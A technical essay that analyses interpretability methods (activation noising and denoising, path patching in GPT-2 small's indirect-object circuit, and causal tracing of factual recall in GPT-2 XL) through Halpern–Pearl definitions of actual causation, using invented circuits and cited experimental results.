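The input to the OR circuit and the idle input to the gated circuit have identical scores. The interaction does not distinguish them because it uses only four runs, none of which restores A and B together.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", and the corrupted prompts used names that did not repeat. Restoring one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. This head ranked first by denoising and twelfth by noising. By contrast, all nine heads involved in detecting the repeated name ranked among the top 26 by noising, but only one did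 by denoising.

A negative interaction did not reliably identify redundancy. Four backup heads behaved like the main name-copying heads and had negative interactions, but ablating the main heads hardly changed the effect of three of them. Another backup head had an interaction close to zero, yet its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same ablation. Identifying which heads stood in for others required experiments on combinations of heads.

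The same study found that restoring more of the clean state can make the answer worse, as in the gated circuit. After the researchers corrupted the 26 heads of the known circuit, corrupting all the others too raised the logit difference by 1.08. If they had started with every head corrupted, restoring the heads outside the circuit would therefore have lowered it by the same amount.

How far the two directions disagree depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth score,

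INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is an average of the score's second derivatives. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the two changes have effects that simply add. When the prompts differed by one word, as in a subject-verb agreement task, the noising and denoising rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. For the name task with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

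Heimersheim and Nanda recommend similar prompts for exploratory work, partly because they make noising less sensitive and denoising more sensitive. But even when the two directions agree closely, one or both can miss causes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name task by swapping the two names, so that one name still repeated, the two directions' rankings correlated at 0.919. Yet noising ranked all four heads of one type that helps detect repetition outside the top 26, including a head that had ranked second under noising with unrelated names.

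## Path patching in the indirect object identification circuit

The name task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). That study traced how GPT-2 small solves the task and introduced path patching, a method that tests connections between components instead of whole components. In one of the method's forward passes, the experimenter changes a single attention head and freezes all the others at their clean values. For most of the connections that Wang and colleagues tested, this freezing is not a witness for the changed head, although it resembles one, because the run that produces the score restores that head to its clean value.

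### The task and the circuit

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and not the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and scored the model by the logit difference between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

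*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of the paper's prompts for this task correctly. The gap may come from a stricter standard of success, under which "Mary" must be more probable than every other token, not just "John". In Halpern–Pearl terms, the two standards would define different outcomes φ, with different causes. A component that makes names more probable relative to other words could be a cause of "Mary" ranking first without affecting whether "Mary" ranks above "John".

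Wang and colleagues proposed that the model identifies the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed most of this computation to 26 attention heads. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Heads | Name | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
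| 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Induction heads | Send a similar signal by attending to the position after the first "John" |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
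| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The other eight are backup name movers, which take over when an experimenter removes the main ones.

### Path patching pass by pass

A head computes its attention pattern by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it could attend to. The vectors that it then moves are its values. Path patching tests whether one head, the sender, affects a receiver further on. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of some later heads, or the final state of the residual stream. The method takes four forward passes:

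1. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output of every head. This prompt follows the same template but has three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the same outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Recompute the MLPs and the normalization steps, and record the value that the receiver would take.
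4. Run the clean prompt again, changing only the receiver, which takes the recorded value. Recompute everything after it.

Wang and colleagues measured the connection's importance as the difference between the score in the final pass and the score in the clean run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Because path patching recomputes the MLPs, a sender's direct effect on a receiver includes both what the sender adds to the residual stream and any change it causes in what the MLPs add. The method excludes only routes through another attention head. It therefore treats the MLPs as part of the connections between heads, even though they contribute to the task. Wang and colleagues found that the model could usually still do the task when they knocked out any one MLP other than the first, but failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first.

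The effect is also direct only between sender and receiver. In the final pass, later heads can change in response to the altered receiver, so the score reflects the receiver's total effect on the output, including any compensation by other heads.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. When they patched the path from each head to the output at the last position of the prompt, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 produced large drops in the logit difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 produced large increases. Further checks supported the idea that the first three heads copy names. These heads' average attention to the indirect object was 0.59. When they simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

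Wang and colleagues next found four S-inhibition heads that affect the name movers' queries. Patching all four paths at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads depend in turn on heads at the second "John". Wang and colleagues found heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 by patching paths to the S-inhibition heads' values, and heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 by patching paths to their keys. They report that 0.1 and 3.0 had a reversed effect in the test on keys, so the same head can help the right answer along one connection and hurt it along another. Patching paths to the induction heads' keys identified 2.2 and 4.11, which completed the circuit.

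To learn what the S-inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four from prompts with altered names or altered word order, and froze nothing. They distinguished a position signal, which marks where the first "John" is, from a token signal, which carries the name itself. The mean logit differences were:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
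|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position and token signals roughly add. The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token predicts the scores with an average error of 7% of the baseline, where each signal is 1 for original and −1 for inverted, and the token signal is 0 for an unrelated name. Changing the position signal in the earlier duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name caused less than 8%.

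These results come closest in the study to a but-for test of the model's choice. Inverting the position signal moves the average logit difference below zero, so on a typical prompt "John" would score higher than "Mary". The candidate cause is all four S-inhibition heads together. AC3 requires checking whether a smaller group would be enough, and the experiment does not show this.

The circuit describes how the model handles a family of prompts, but the model can handle a particular prompt differently. Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both names occur twice, for instance by adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7% of the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. This fits the claim that the model relies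 on detecting repetition. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the circuit does not explain.

### Later changes to the method

Wang and colleagues noised every connection they tested, so they could miss redundant ones. Chen and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk in their gate classification by also denoising each connection, though this can include connections that were idle on the clean prompt.

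Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in 2026 that the choice of corrupted prompt also limits the results. They swapped the two names instead of using unrelated ones. A head that only signals that some name has repeated has nearly the same output on the original and swapped prompts. If that head were the sender, the receiver's recorded value would hardly change, and the connection would seem unimportant unless the experimenter also tried another corrupted prompt.

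### What the final pass is a witness for

When the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, path patching does produce an ordinary witness. Only normalization and the conversion into logits follow this state, so the final pass gives the same output as the pass before it. That output comes from setting the sender to its corrupted value x′ and holding the other 143 heads at their clean values. If the correct name no longer has the higher logit on a given prompt, the run satisfies AC2(a-m) for the sender, with the other heads as W. Wang and colleagues do not propose this reading.

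For any other receiver, the final pass leaves the sender at its clean value and changes only the receiver. As a test of whole components, this is a but-for test of the receiver's value. The sender only helps determine the alternative value that the receiver takes. The final pass is therefore not a witness for the sender, because such a witness has to change the sender's value.

An invented circuit shows why the difference matters. Head H is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and a later head N copies H's value. The score is d = 3N − 4H + 2, and the circuit outputs "Mary" if d > 0. When H is 1, it lowers the score by 4 directly and raises it by 3 through N.

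| Run | H | N | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H noised | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H noised, N frozen clean | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Path from H to N patched, final pass | 1 | 0 | −2 |

"Mary" loses only in the last row, where H has its actual value. That row shows that N = 1 is a but-for cause of the win, but it cannot show that H = 1 is a cause. The two rows that change H cover every choice of W, and "Mary" loses in neither, so in this model H = 1 is not a cause of the win under the modified definition.

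The verdict changes if the direct connection from H to the output gets its own variable, E. Then E = H and d = 3N − 4E + 2. Setting H to 0 while holding E at its actual value of 1 gives N = 0 and d = −2, so H = 1 is now a cause of the win, with witness ({E}, 1, 0). The output is the same as in the final pass of path patching, but here the sender, H, has changed and its direct connection to the output is frozen.

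This problem arises throughout a transformer, because every head adds its output directly to the residual stream. To isolate a head's effect through a later component, the experimenter must keep the head's direct contribution to the output clean, but that direct path contains no component to freeze.

H is a genuine cause only if the model has variables for connections as well as whole components. If it has variables only for whole components, H is a spurious cause, since removing it would have increased the lead of "Mary". The case resembles Hitchcock's boulder, which becomes a cause of the hiker's survival only if the model has a variable for the boulder near his head. Hitchcock rejected that model as far-fetched, but a variable for a connection is easier to defend in one respect. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, says that adding a variable commits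 the modeller to being able to intervene on it, and in a neural network the experimenter can intervene on a connection by sending one value to N and another to the output.

### Giving every path its own copy

Edge variables do not always reproduce path patching. When Wang and colleagues patched the name movers' queries, the receivers were heads 9.6 and 9.9 in layer 9 and head 10.0 in layer 10. The layer 9 MLP comes between them. It takes one value when the query of 10.0 is computed, responding to the altered sender while 9.6 and 9.9 stay clean, and another when the output is computed, responding to the altered 9.6 and 9.9 while the sender stays clean. A single variable cannot take both values in one run, whichever of its connections the experimenter freezes.

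*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) solves this with an operation called Treeify. Wherever several later nodes use the same result, Treeify copies the whole computation that produced it, so that each of those nodes has its own copy. It repeats this back to the input, so the finished graph has one copy of the input for every path through the network.

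Their example is a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, and connections that skip each layer:

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x), where A(x) = f₀(x) + x.

Written out in full, with a separate label for each occurrence of x, this becomes

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test the path that runs through both f₀ and f₁, the experimenter gives x₃ its value from the other prompt and leaves the other copies unchanged. For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = max(0, z − 2), with x = 1 on the clean prompt and x = 0 on the other. The clean output is 4, and changing x₃ alone lowers it to 3. Replacing the output of f₀ everywhere, which changes both x₁ and x₃, lowers the final output to 1, so most of the influence of f₀ does not pass through f₁.

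Hitchcock's path rule could not separate these routes. Every variable on the direct route from f₀ through A to the output is also on the longer route through f₁, so freezing a variable cannot block the direct route without also blocking the longer one. Separating the routes requires a larger graph, because each layer with a skip connection doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which gives 2^24 paths even if one ignores token positions and treats each attention layer as a single function.

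Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually run the test in the opposite direction from Wang and colleagues. They propose a set of important paths, feed the other prompt into all the remaining paths, and measure how much the output changes. In one experiment, they tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. When a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head predicts B. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and the induction head uses this record to find B. The paths in that account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths for the first layer's processing of the same token, for matching sequences of several tokens, and for one head's tendency to repeat earlier words raised the figure to 73.5%.

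They stress that a high figure shows sufficiency, not completeness. Suppose a majority vote among five identical components determines the output. Any three of them reproduce the output, so a hypothesis that includes only those three passes perfectly. Under the modified definition, each of the five is part of a cause, because changing any three reverses the result and changing only two does not. The test therefore misses two components that belong to causes.

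*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) fits path patching into a general theory of interventions on networks. An interchange intervention fixes variables at the values they would have on other inputs. A recursive interchange intervention fixes variables at values that come from an earlier interchange intervention. Path patching has this nested form because one pass changes the sender and freezes the other heads, and the final pass fixes the receiver at the resulting value. This description requires no edge variables, since it specifies which runs to perform and not which events are causes.

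### Added variables and changing verdicts

An analyst who does want to make the sender a cause needs the extra variables, and they can change other verdicts too. In the forest fire, lightning and a match each suffice, and under the modified definition each is only part of a cause. Halpern adds three variables for how the fire started:

lightning alone = L ∧ ¬MD; match alone = ¬L ∧ MD; both = L ∧ MD.

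The forest burns if any of the three variables is 1. In the actual context, only "both" is 1. If we remove the lightning and hold "match alone" at its actual value of 0, all three are 0 and the forest doesn't burn. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and so is the match, by the same argument. Halpern defends this result for the same reason he defends the result with a single added variable.

The match is part of a cause in the simplest model. It is not part of any cause when only "match alone" is added, and it is a full cause after all three additions. The equations relating lightning, match and fire are the same in all three models.

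Halpern (2014) calls such a change a conservative extension because the new model adds variables but preserves every relation among the old ones under all interventions on them. Edge variables qualify, because E = H leaves the score the same function of H and N as before. Under the updated definition, conservative extensions can reverse a verdict any number of times. Halpern starts with two unrelated events, A = 1 and B = 1. He adds a variable X₁, whose actual value is 1, and sets B to 0 if A and X₁ are both 0. A = 1 is then a cause of B = 1 under the contingency X₁ = 0. Next he adds Y₁, which copies X₁, and changes the rule so that B = 0 if A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, or if A = 1 while X₁ and Y₁ differ. The contingency now has to set both X₁ and Y₁ to 0, but B becomes 0 when X₁ alone returns to 1 while A = 1. This violates AC2(b-u), so A = 1 is no longer a cause. Each further pair of variables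 makes A = 1 a cause and then a non-cause again.

The modified definition is more stable, although Halpern's theorem does not cover it. Suppose a single component is a cause in the smaller model. Its witness involves only old variables at their actual values. Halpern proves that a conservative extension preserves the truth of every statement about old variables, so the same witness works in the larger model. Splitting a network's components into edges and paths can therefore turn a component that was not a cause by itself into one that is, but it cannot do the reverse.

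Halpern also gives a condition that prevents added variables from creating new causes. He ranks states by how normal they are and counts a witness only if the state it creates is at least as normal as the actual one. If every state in which a new variable violates its own equation fails this test, a single variable that was not a cause remains a non-cause, however many variables the analyst adds. Halpern proves this for the updated definition. The reasoning also applies to the modified definition, because freezing a new variable changes nothing if its value agrees with its equation and disqualifies the witness if it doesn't.

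In path patching, the condition would rule out every useful freeze of an edge variable, because each one violates an equation, just as freezing E at 1 while H is 0 violates E = H. Edge variables could then never make a sender a cause if it was not one already. Halpern calls the assumption strong, and an interpretability researcher might reject it, since the purpose of the experiment is to send different values to different readers. The researcher would then need another reason to accept the extra causes.

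### Path patching as a measure of effects

One can avoid the problem by denying that path patching tests for actual causes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identify their procedure with Judea Pearl's path-specific effect, in which the input takes a new value along selected paths and keeps a reference value along all the others, and they say the two are exactly equal in a deterministic network. On this view, path patching measures how much of an effect travels along a path, and the researcher need not decide whether anything was an actual cause of the answer.

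Mediation theory distinguishes several such effects. Let h and h′ be the sender's clean and corrupted values, M the mediators (the later components that might carry its influence), and M(h) the values they take when the sender has value h. Let Y(h, m) be the score when the sender has value h and the mediators have values m.

- The controlled direct effect at m is Y(h′, m) − Y(h, m). The experimenter chooses m and holds the mediators there in both runs.
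- The natural direct effect is Y(h′, M(h)) − Y(h, M(h)). The mediators keep the values they had before the sender changed.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(h, M(h′)) − Y(h, M(h)). The sender stays put, and the mediators respond as if it had changed.

In the circuit with H and N, the natural direct effect of changing H is 5 − 1 = 4. Path patching from H to N measures the natural indirect effect, which is −2 − 1 = −3. The total effect is 2 − 1 = 1, which equals their sum here but need not when the sender and the mediators interact. These effects fully describe the circuit. H hurts the answer directly and helps it through N, and the harm is larger. Adding the variable E changes none of these effects, but it switches the Halpern–Pearl verdict on H from non-cause to cause.

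Measuring effects also preserves their sizes and signs, needs no threshold, and gives quantities that can be meaningfully averaged over prompts. In studies of people, natural effects are hard to estimate because nobody can observe a patient who receives one treatment while the mediators behave as they would under another, but an experimenter can run a network in exactly that state. The published claims fit better with treating path patching as a measurement of effects. Wang and colleagues describe it as a generalization of causal mediation analysis, and their tests of paths to the logits measure a natural direct effect, with the other heads as mediators and the MLPs counted as part of the direct path.

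For a single prompt, freezing the mediators at their clean values gives both the controlled and the natural direct effect, because the chosen m is M(h). The two effects can differ when the experimenter uses another value, such as an average over many prompts. This matches a division among the Halpern–Pearl definitions. A natural direct effect that removes the outcome provides a witness under the modified definition, since the mediators keep their actual values. A controlled direct effect at other values provides only the contingency in AC2(a), and AC2(b) or AC2(b-u) is still needed to rule out false causes. In the prisoner example, A's loading of the gun has no natural direct effect on the death, because B never shot. It has a controlled direct effect when B is set to shoot and C is set not to, yet it is not a cause under the updated or modified definition.

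The actual-cause reading adds a claim about what was decisive. An effect of −3 reverses the answer when "Mary" leads by 1 but not when it leads by 5, and an average effect does not distinguish these prompts. A path-specific effect of zero shows that the path carried no effect while everything else stayed clean, but it rules out an actual cause for only one choice of W. When one source feeds two redundant copies, for example, the path through each copy has zero effect on the output, although the source is a but-for cause.

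Some uses of path patching concern particular outputs. In one version, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fix one text, replace the values on the supposedly unimportant paths with values from many other texts, and record the change in the model's loss at each word. In an article that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and later repeats the word "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk", but the next word was "Jazz". Cutting some of the paths through an induction head improved the model's prediction because it weakened the tendency to repeat "Folk". The context here is a single text, as the Halpern–Pearl definitions require. To make a claim about actual causation, one would still have to define the outcome, such as "Folk" being the top prediction, and check whether it disappears for at least one of the replacement texts.

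## Causal tracing with MLPs held at corrupted values

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) froze components at corrupted values, whereas the path patching experiments on GPT-2 small froze heads at their clean values. They wanted to find where a language model recalls a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and whether its MLPs are responsible. Like other denoising runs, their runs give no witness for the clean answer under the modified definition, and the updated definition requires further checks.

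### Noise and restoration

Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenters add Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. In the third run, they keep the noisy embeddings but reset one hidden state, the residual stream at one token after one layer, to its clean value. Everything later is recomputed. If o is the correct answer, the indirect effect of the hidden state is

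IE = P(o with the state restored) − P(o in the corrupted run).

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 prompts about facts the model knew, with ten noise samples for each. The average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The largest average gains from restoration were:

| Restored | Position | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
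| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 8.0 |

They restored MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time because restoring one layer usually had a negligible effect. Hidden states had strong effects at the last subject token, which was the new finding, and at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer there.

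The averages hide differences between prompts. In a typical text, some group of ten MLPs nearly restored the original prediction. The best group raised the probability to 23.6% on average, although choosing it after seeing the results biases this figure upward. The important token is not always the last one in the subject. When predicting the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the model relied on "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

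### Severing the MLPs

A restored state can affect the answer through later MLPs at the same token, later attention outputs at that token, or attention heads at later tokens that read from it. To isolate the first route, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the token during the corrupted run. They then restored the hidden state as before, but held the later MLP outputs at their recorded values so that the restored state could not change them. In a parallel experiment, they held the attention outputs at that token. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls this procedure severed causal tracing.

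With the MLPs severed, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention did not produce this difference between layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact. They proposed that these MLPs receive an encoding of the subject and add its memorized properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

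The freeze covers only one token, so MLPs at later tokens still respond, and attention heads there can still read the restored state. The attention result therefore does not show that the model can recall a fact without attention, which is the only way for information to leave the subject token.

The same pattern appears in other models. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The gap between the ordinary and MLP-severed effects shrank after layer 8, and they chose layers 3 to 8 to edit facts in. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the test on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model from Google, and found the largest difference between severing MLPs and severing attention in layers 3 to 10.

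### Which event the severed run explains

Meng and colleagues describe severing as a way to probe path-specific effects for paths that avoid the MLPs. Reading it as a test of actual causation adds to their account, and the result of that test depends on which event one wants to explain.

Suppose the event is the clean answer. Let E be the subject embeddings, H the hidden state, and M the later MLP outputs at the same token. Let h be the clean value of H, and let e\*, h\* and m\* be the corrupted values. The outcome φ is that "Seattle" is the top prediction. If E, H and M all take their corrupted values, the result is just the corrupted run, because the MLPs would have produced m\* anyway. AC2(a) therefore holds whenever the noise removes "Seattle". The severed run then tests

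[H ← h, E ← e\*, M ← m\*] φ,

which is one instance of AC2(b). If φ fails here, as the averages suggest it often would for low layers, {E, M} is not an acceptable contingency for H. But H could still be a cause under a different contingency, such as {E} alone. Losing the effect under severing is not evidence that the early state was unimportant.

The loss does provide evidence about the MLPs. Suppose the ordinary restored run is the actual situation and "Seattle" has returned. If resetting M to m\* removes it again, and no smaller group of MLPs would have been enough to satisfy AC2, the MLPs' response is a but-for cause of the recovery. This is close to what Meng and colleagues conclude. However, the recovery happens in an artificial run, with noisy embeddings and a clean state inserted partway through. On the clean prompt, attention might already have carried the fact to later tokens before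 the layer in question, which would make the later MLPs redundant.

The third possible event is the failure on the noisy input. The context is now the corrupted run, so m\* is the actual value of M and the modified definition allows the freeze. If the severed restoration brings back "Seattle", then H = h\* was an actual cause of the failure, with witness (M, m\*, h). Usually the ordinary restoration, with nothing frozen, would already have shown this. Severing the MLPs identifies an additional cause only if their response would have undone the restoration. In that case, the same pair of runs gives opposite results for the two prompts. The modified definition accepts the witness for the failure, but AC2(b-u) rejects the contingency for the clean answer because φ fails once the MLPs can respond.

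Applying any of these readings requires an event on a single prompt, which average probabilities do not provide. Restoring the most effective hidden state at the last subject token, chosen separately for each prompt, raised the average probability only to 19.5%, compared with 27.0% in clean runs. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference between the true answer and a false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. This score is easier to convert into an event.

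### Checks made and checks missing

Under AC2(b-u), the outcome has to survive when any subset of the contingency variables keeps its corrupted values and the rest are recomputed. The ordinary trace is therefore one of the checks on the severed trace. For the contingency {E, M}, the checks are:

| Held at corrupted values | Resulting run | Reported in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| E and all of M | Severed trace | Yes |
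| E only | Ordinary trace | Yes |
| E and some of M | Partly severed trace | No |
| M only | Clean prompt with corrupted MLP outputs | No |
| Nothing | Clean run | Yes |
| Any of the above, with other states reset to clean values | Trace with further restorations | No, except where this is just the clean run |

H has its clean value in every row. The third row alone contains more than two billion runs if H is the state after layer 15 of GPT-2 XL. The model has 32 later MLPs at that token. The last one cannot affect the answer because no attention layer comes after it, but the other 31 have 2^31 subsets.

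An invented circuit shows how the ordinary and severed traces can both succeed while a partly severed one fails. H copies the embedding E, and two later MLPs, M₁ and M₂, copy H. The score is d = 2H − 3M₁ + 3M₂ − 1, and the circuit gives the correct answer if d > 0.

| Run | H | M₁ | M₂ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| H restored, nothing else frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
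| H restored, both MLPs frozen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H restored, only M₁ frozen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| H restored, only M₂ frozen | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

M₂ is a but-for cause of the clean answer, since setting it to 0 in the clean run gives d = −2. Comparing the ordinary and severed traces misses this cause because the MLPs' effects cancel when both are severed, leaving the score unchanged. The last row also violates AC2(b-u), so {E, M₁, M₂} is not an acceptable contingency for H. H is still a cause, because corrupting it alone in the clean run gives d = −1.

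### A partial-restoration experiment

A researcher could look for such failures in a real model, using one prompt and one noise sample at a time. They would first define the outcome and confirm that the noise removes it, then restore H and check that the answer returns both with the MLPs free and with all of them frozen. If it returns only when they are free, {E, M} has already failed, and the test should continue with a smaller set of frozen MLPs.

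If both runs succeed, the researcher should next unfreeze the MLPs one layer at a time, starting from the lowest, then repeat from the highest, and then try random subsets. For each subset, the researcher should also reset some of the other states to their clean values, including states at later tokens. The final runs would use clean embeddings with some or all of the MLPs still held at their corrupted outputs. One failure is enough to reject the contingency. A long series of successes makes it more credible but does not prove that AC2(b-u) holds, because most subsets remain untested.

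An unfrozen MLP must be recomputed, and its new value may be neither clean nor corrupted. A frozen MLP in a lower layer still adds its corrupted output to the residual stream, which changes the input to the MLPs above it. If the name has several tokens, attention can also bring in noise from the other tokens. To test the unfrozen MLP's clean value as well, the researcher would have to treat that MLP as part of Z, the variables outside the contingency.

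*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports one test of this kind on an image model. The experiment restores 64 neurons in an early MLP while holding 36 other neurons at their noisy values, on 72 scenes with three masks each. Three of the held neurons are in the same layer as the restored ones and could not have responded to the restoration, so the hold affects only the other 33. Most of the recovery remains with the hold in place. The experiment tests only one subset of neurons, chosen because the restoration might have worked through them.

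The same paper points out that holding a neuron fixed stops it from changing but leaves its contribution in place. This also applies to the frozen MLPs in a severed trace. If the answer doesn't return, the MLPs may have failed to supply the fact or may have supplied something misleading.

Two other recent methods resemble partial restoration but have different purposes. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which studies facts that change over time, restores an MLP output while the attention output in the same layer stays corrupted, and vice versa. This measures each module's contribution, not whether a restored state's effect depends on later modules. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for a small set of components with a large joint effect. A test of AC2(b-u) could use a similar search to find the subset of frozen MLPs that most reduces the restored state's effect.

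### Noise or a swapped prompt

The site that causal tracing identifies also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared Gaussian noise with swapped prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored five adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but this peak did not stand out with swapped prompts, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped prompts.

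Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model by creating internal states unlike those that arise in training, though they do not conclude that the noise result is an illusion. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, they found that swapped prompts gave the sharper peak. Their evidence for disruption comes from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the name mover heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, their attention to the two names was almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. A restoration can therefore fail because the noise has also disrupted the components that would use the restored value.

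The results may also differ because a swapped prompt tests for components that distinguish the two subjects, while noise tests for any information about the subject that the model needs. With a swapped prompt, as in the earlier prompts about Merkel and Biden, restoring a component does nothing if it represents only what the two subjects share, here that both are landmarks in European capitals. Noise can erase that shared information too. If this explains part of the gap, the two results are compatible, but neither identifies a single location for the fact that holds for every comparison.

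The choice between noise and a swap would also affect a severed trace. Under noise, the frozen MLPs lack a clear subject, whereas after a swap they may carry information about the Colosseum and favour "Rome". If "Paris" then fails to return, competition from the frozen outputs could be the cause, and a logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" would be especially sensitive to that competition.

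Meng and colleagues had tested the robustness of their site by matching the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, using uniform noise, and also corrupting the token after the subject. The site remained, though some effects were smaller. But all of these variations used noise, so they do not settle the disagreement with results from swapped prompts.

Other choices in the original method also made the site look more concentrated. Zhang and Nanda found that, with noise corruption and probability as the score, restoring three, five or ten MLPs together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that restoring the layers jointly may stop corrupted information from passing through them, or that the layers may compute something together that none can compute alone. Under either explanation, one cannot safely infer the effect of a partial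 freeze from the effects of single layers.

The choice of metric affects which token seems most important. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with noise, the total effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times the total at the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but 0.77 times measured by logit difference. They recommend using logit difference and, where possible, swapped prompts instead of noise.

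### Causal tracing in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found the early MLP site in some new kinds of model but not all. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to factual recall than the MLPs did.

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces one such model, LLaDA-8B, replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. Restoring the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8 gives an effect of 0.917, compared with 0.207 for layers 18 to 25. No set of attention outputs exceeds 0.389. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses Gaussian noise and finds the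 same site as in earlier models, but with a weaker peak and recall spread more widely. It also knocks out MLPs, and the effects are again concentrated in early to middle layers at the last subject token. The knockouts add useful evidence because they test whether the MLPs are necessary, whereas *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes causal tracing as finding what is sufficient to retrieve the answer.

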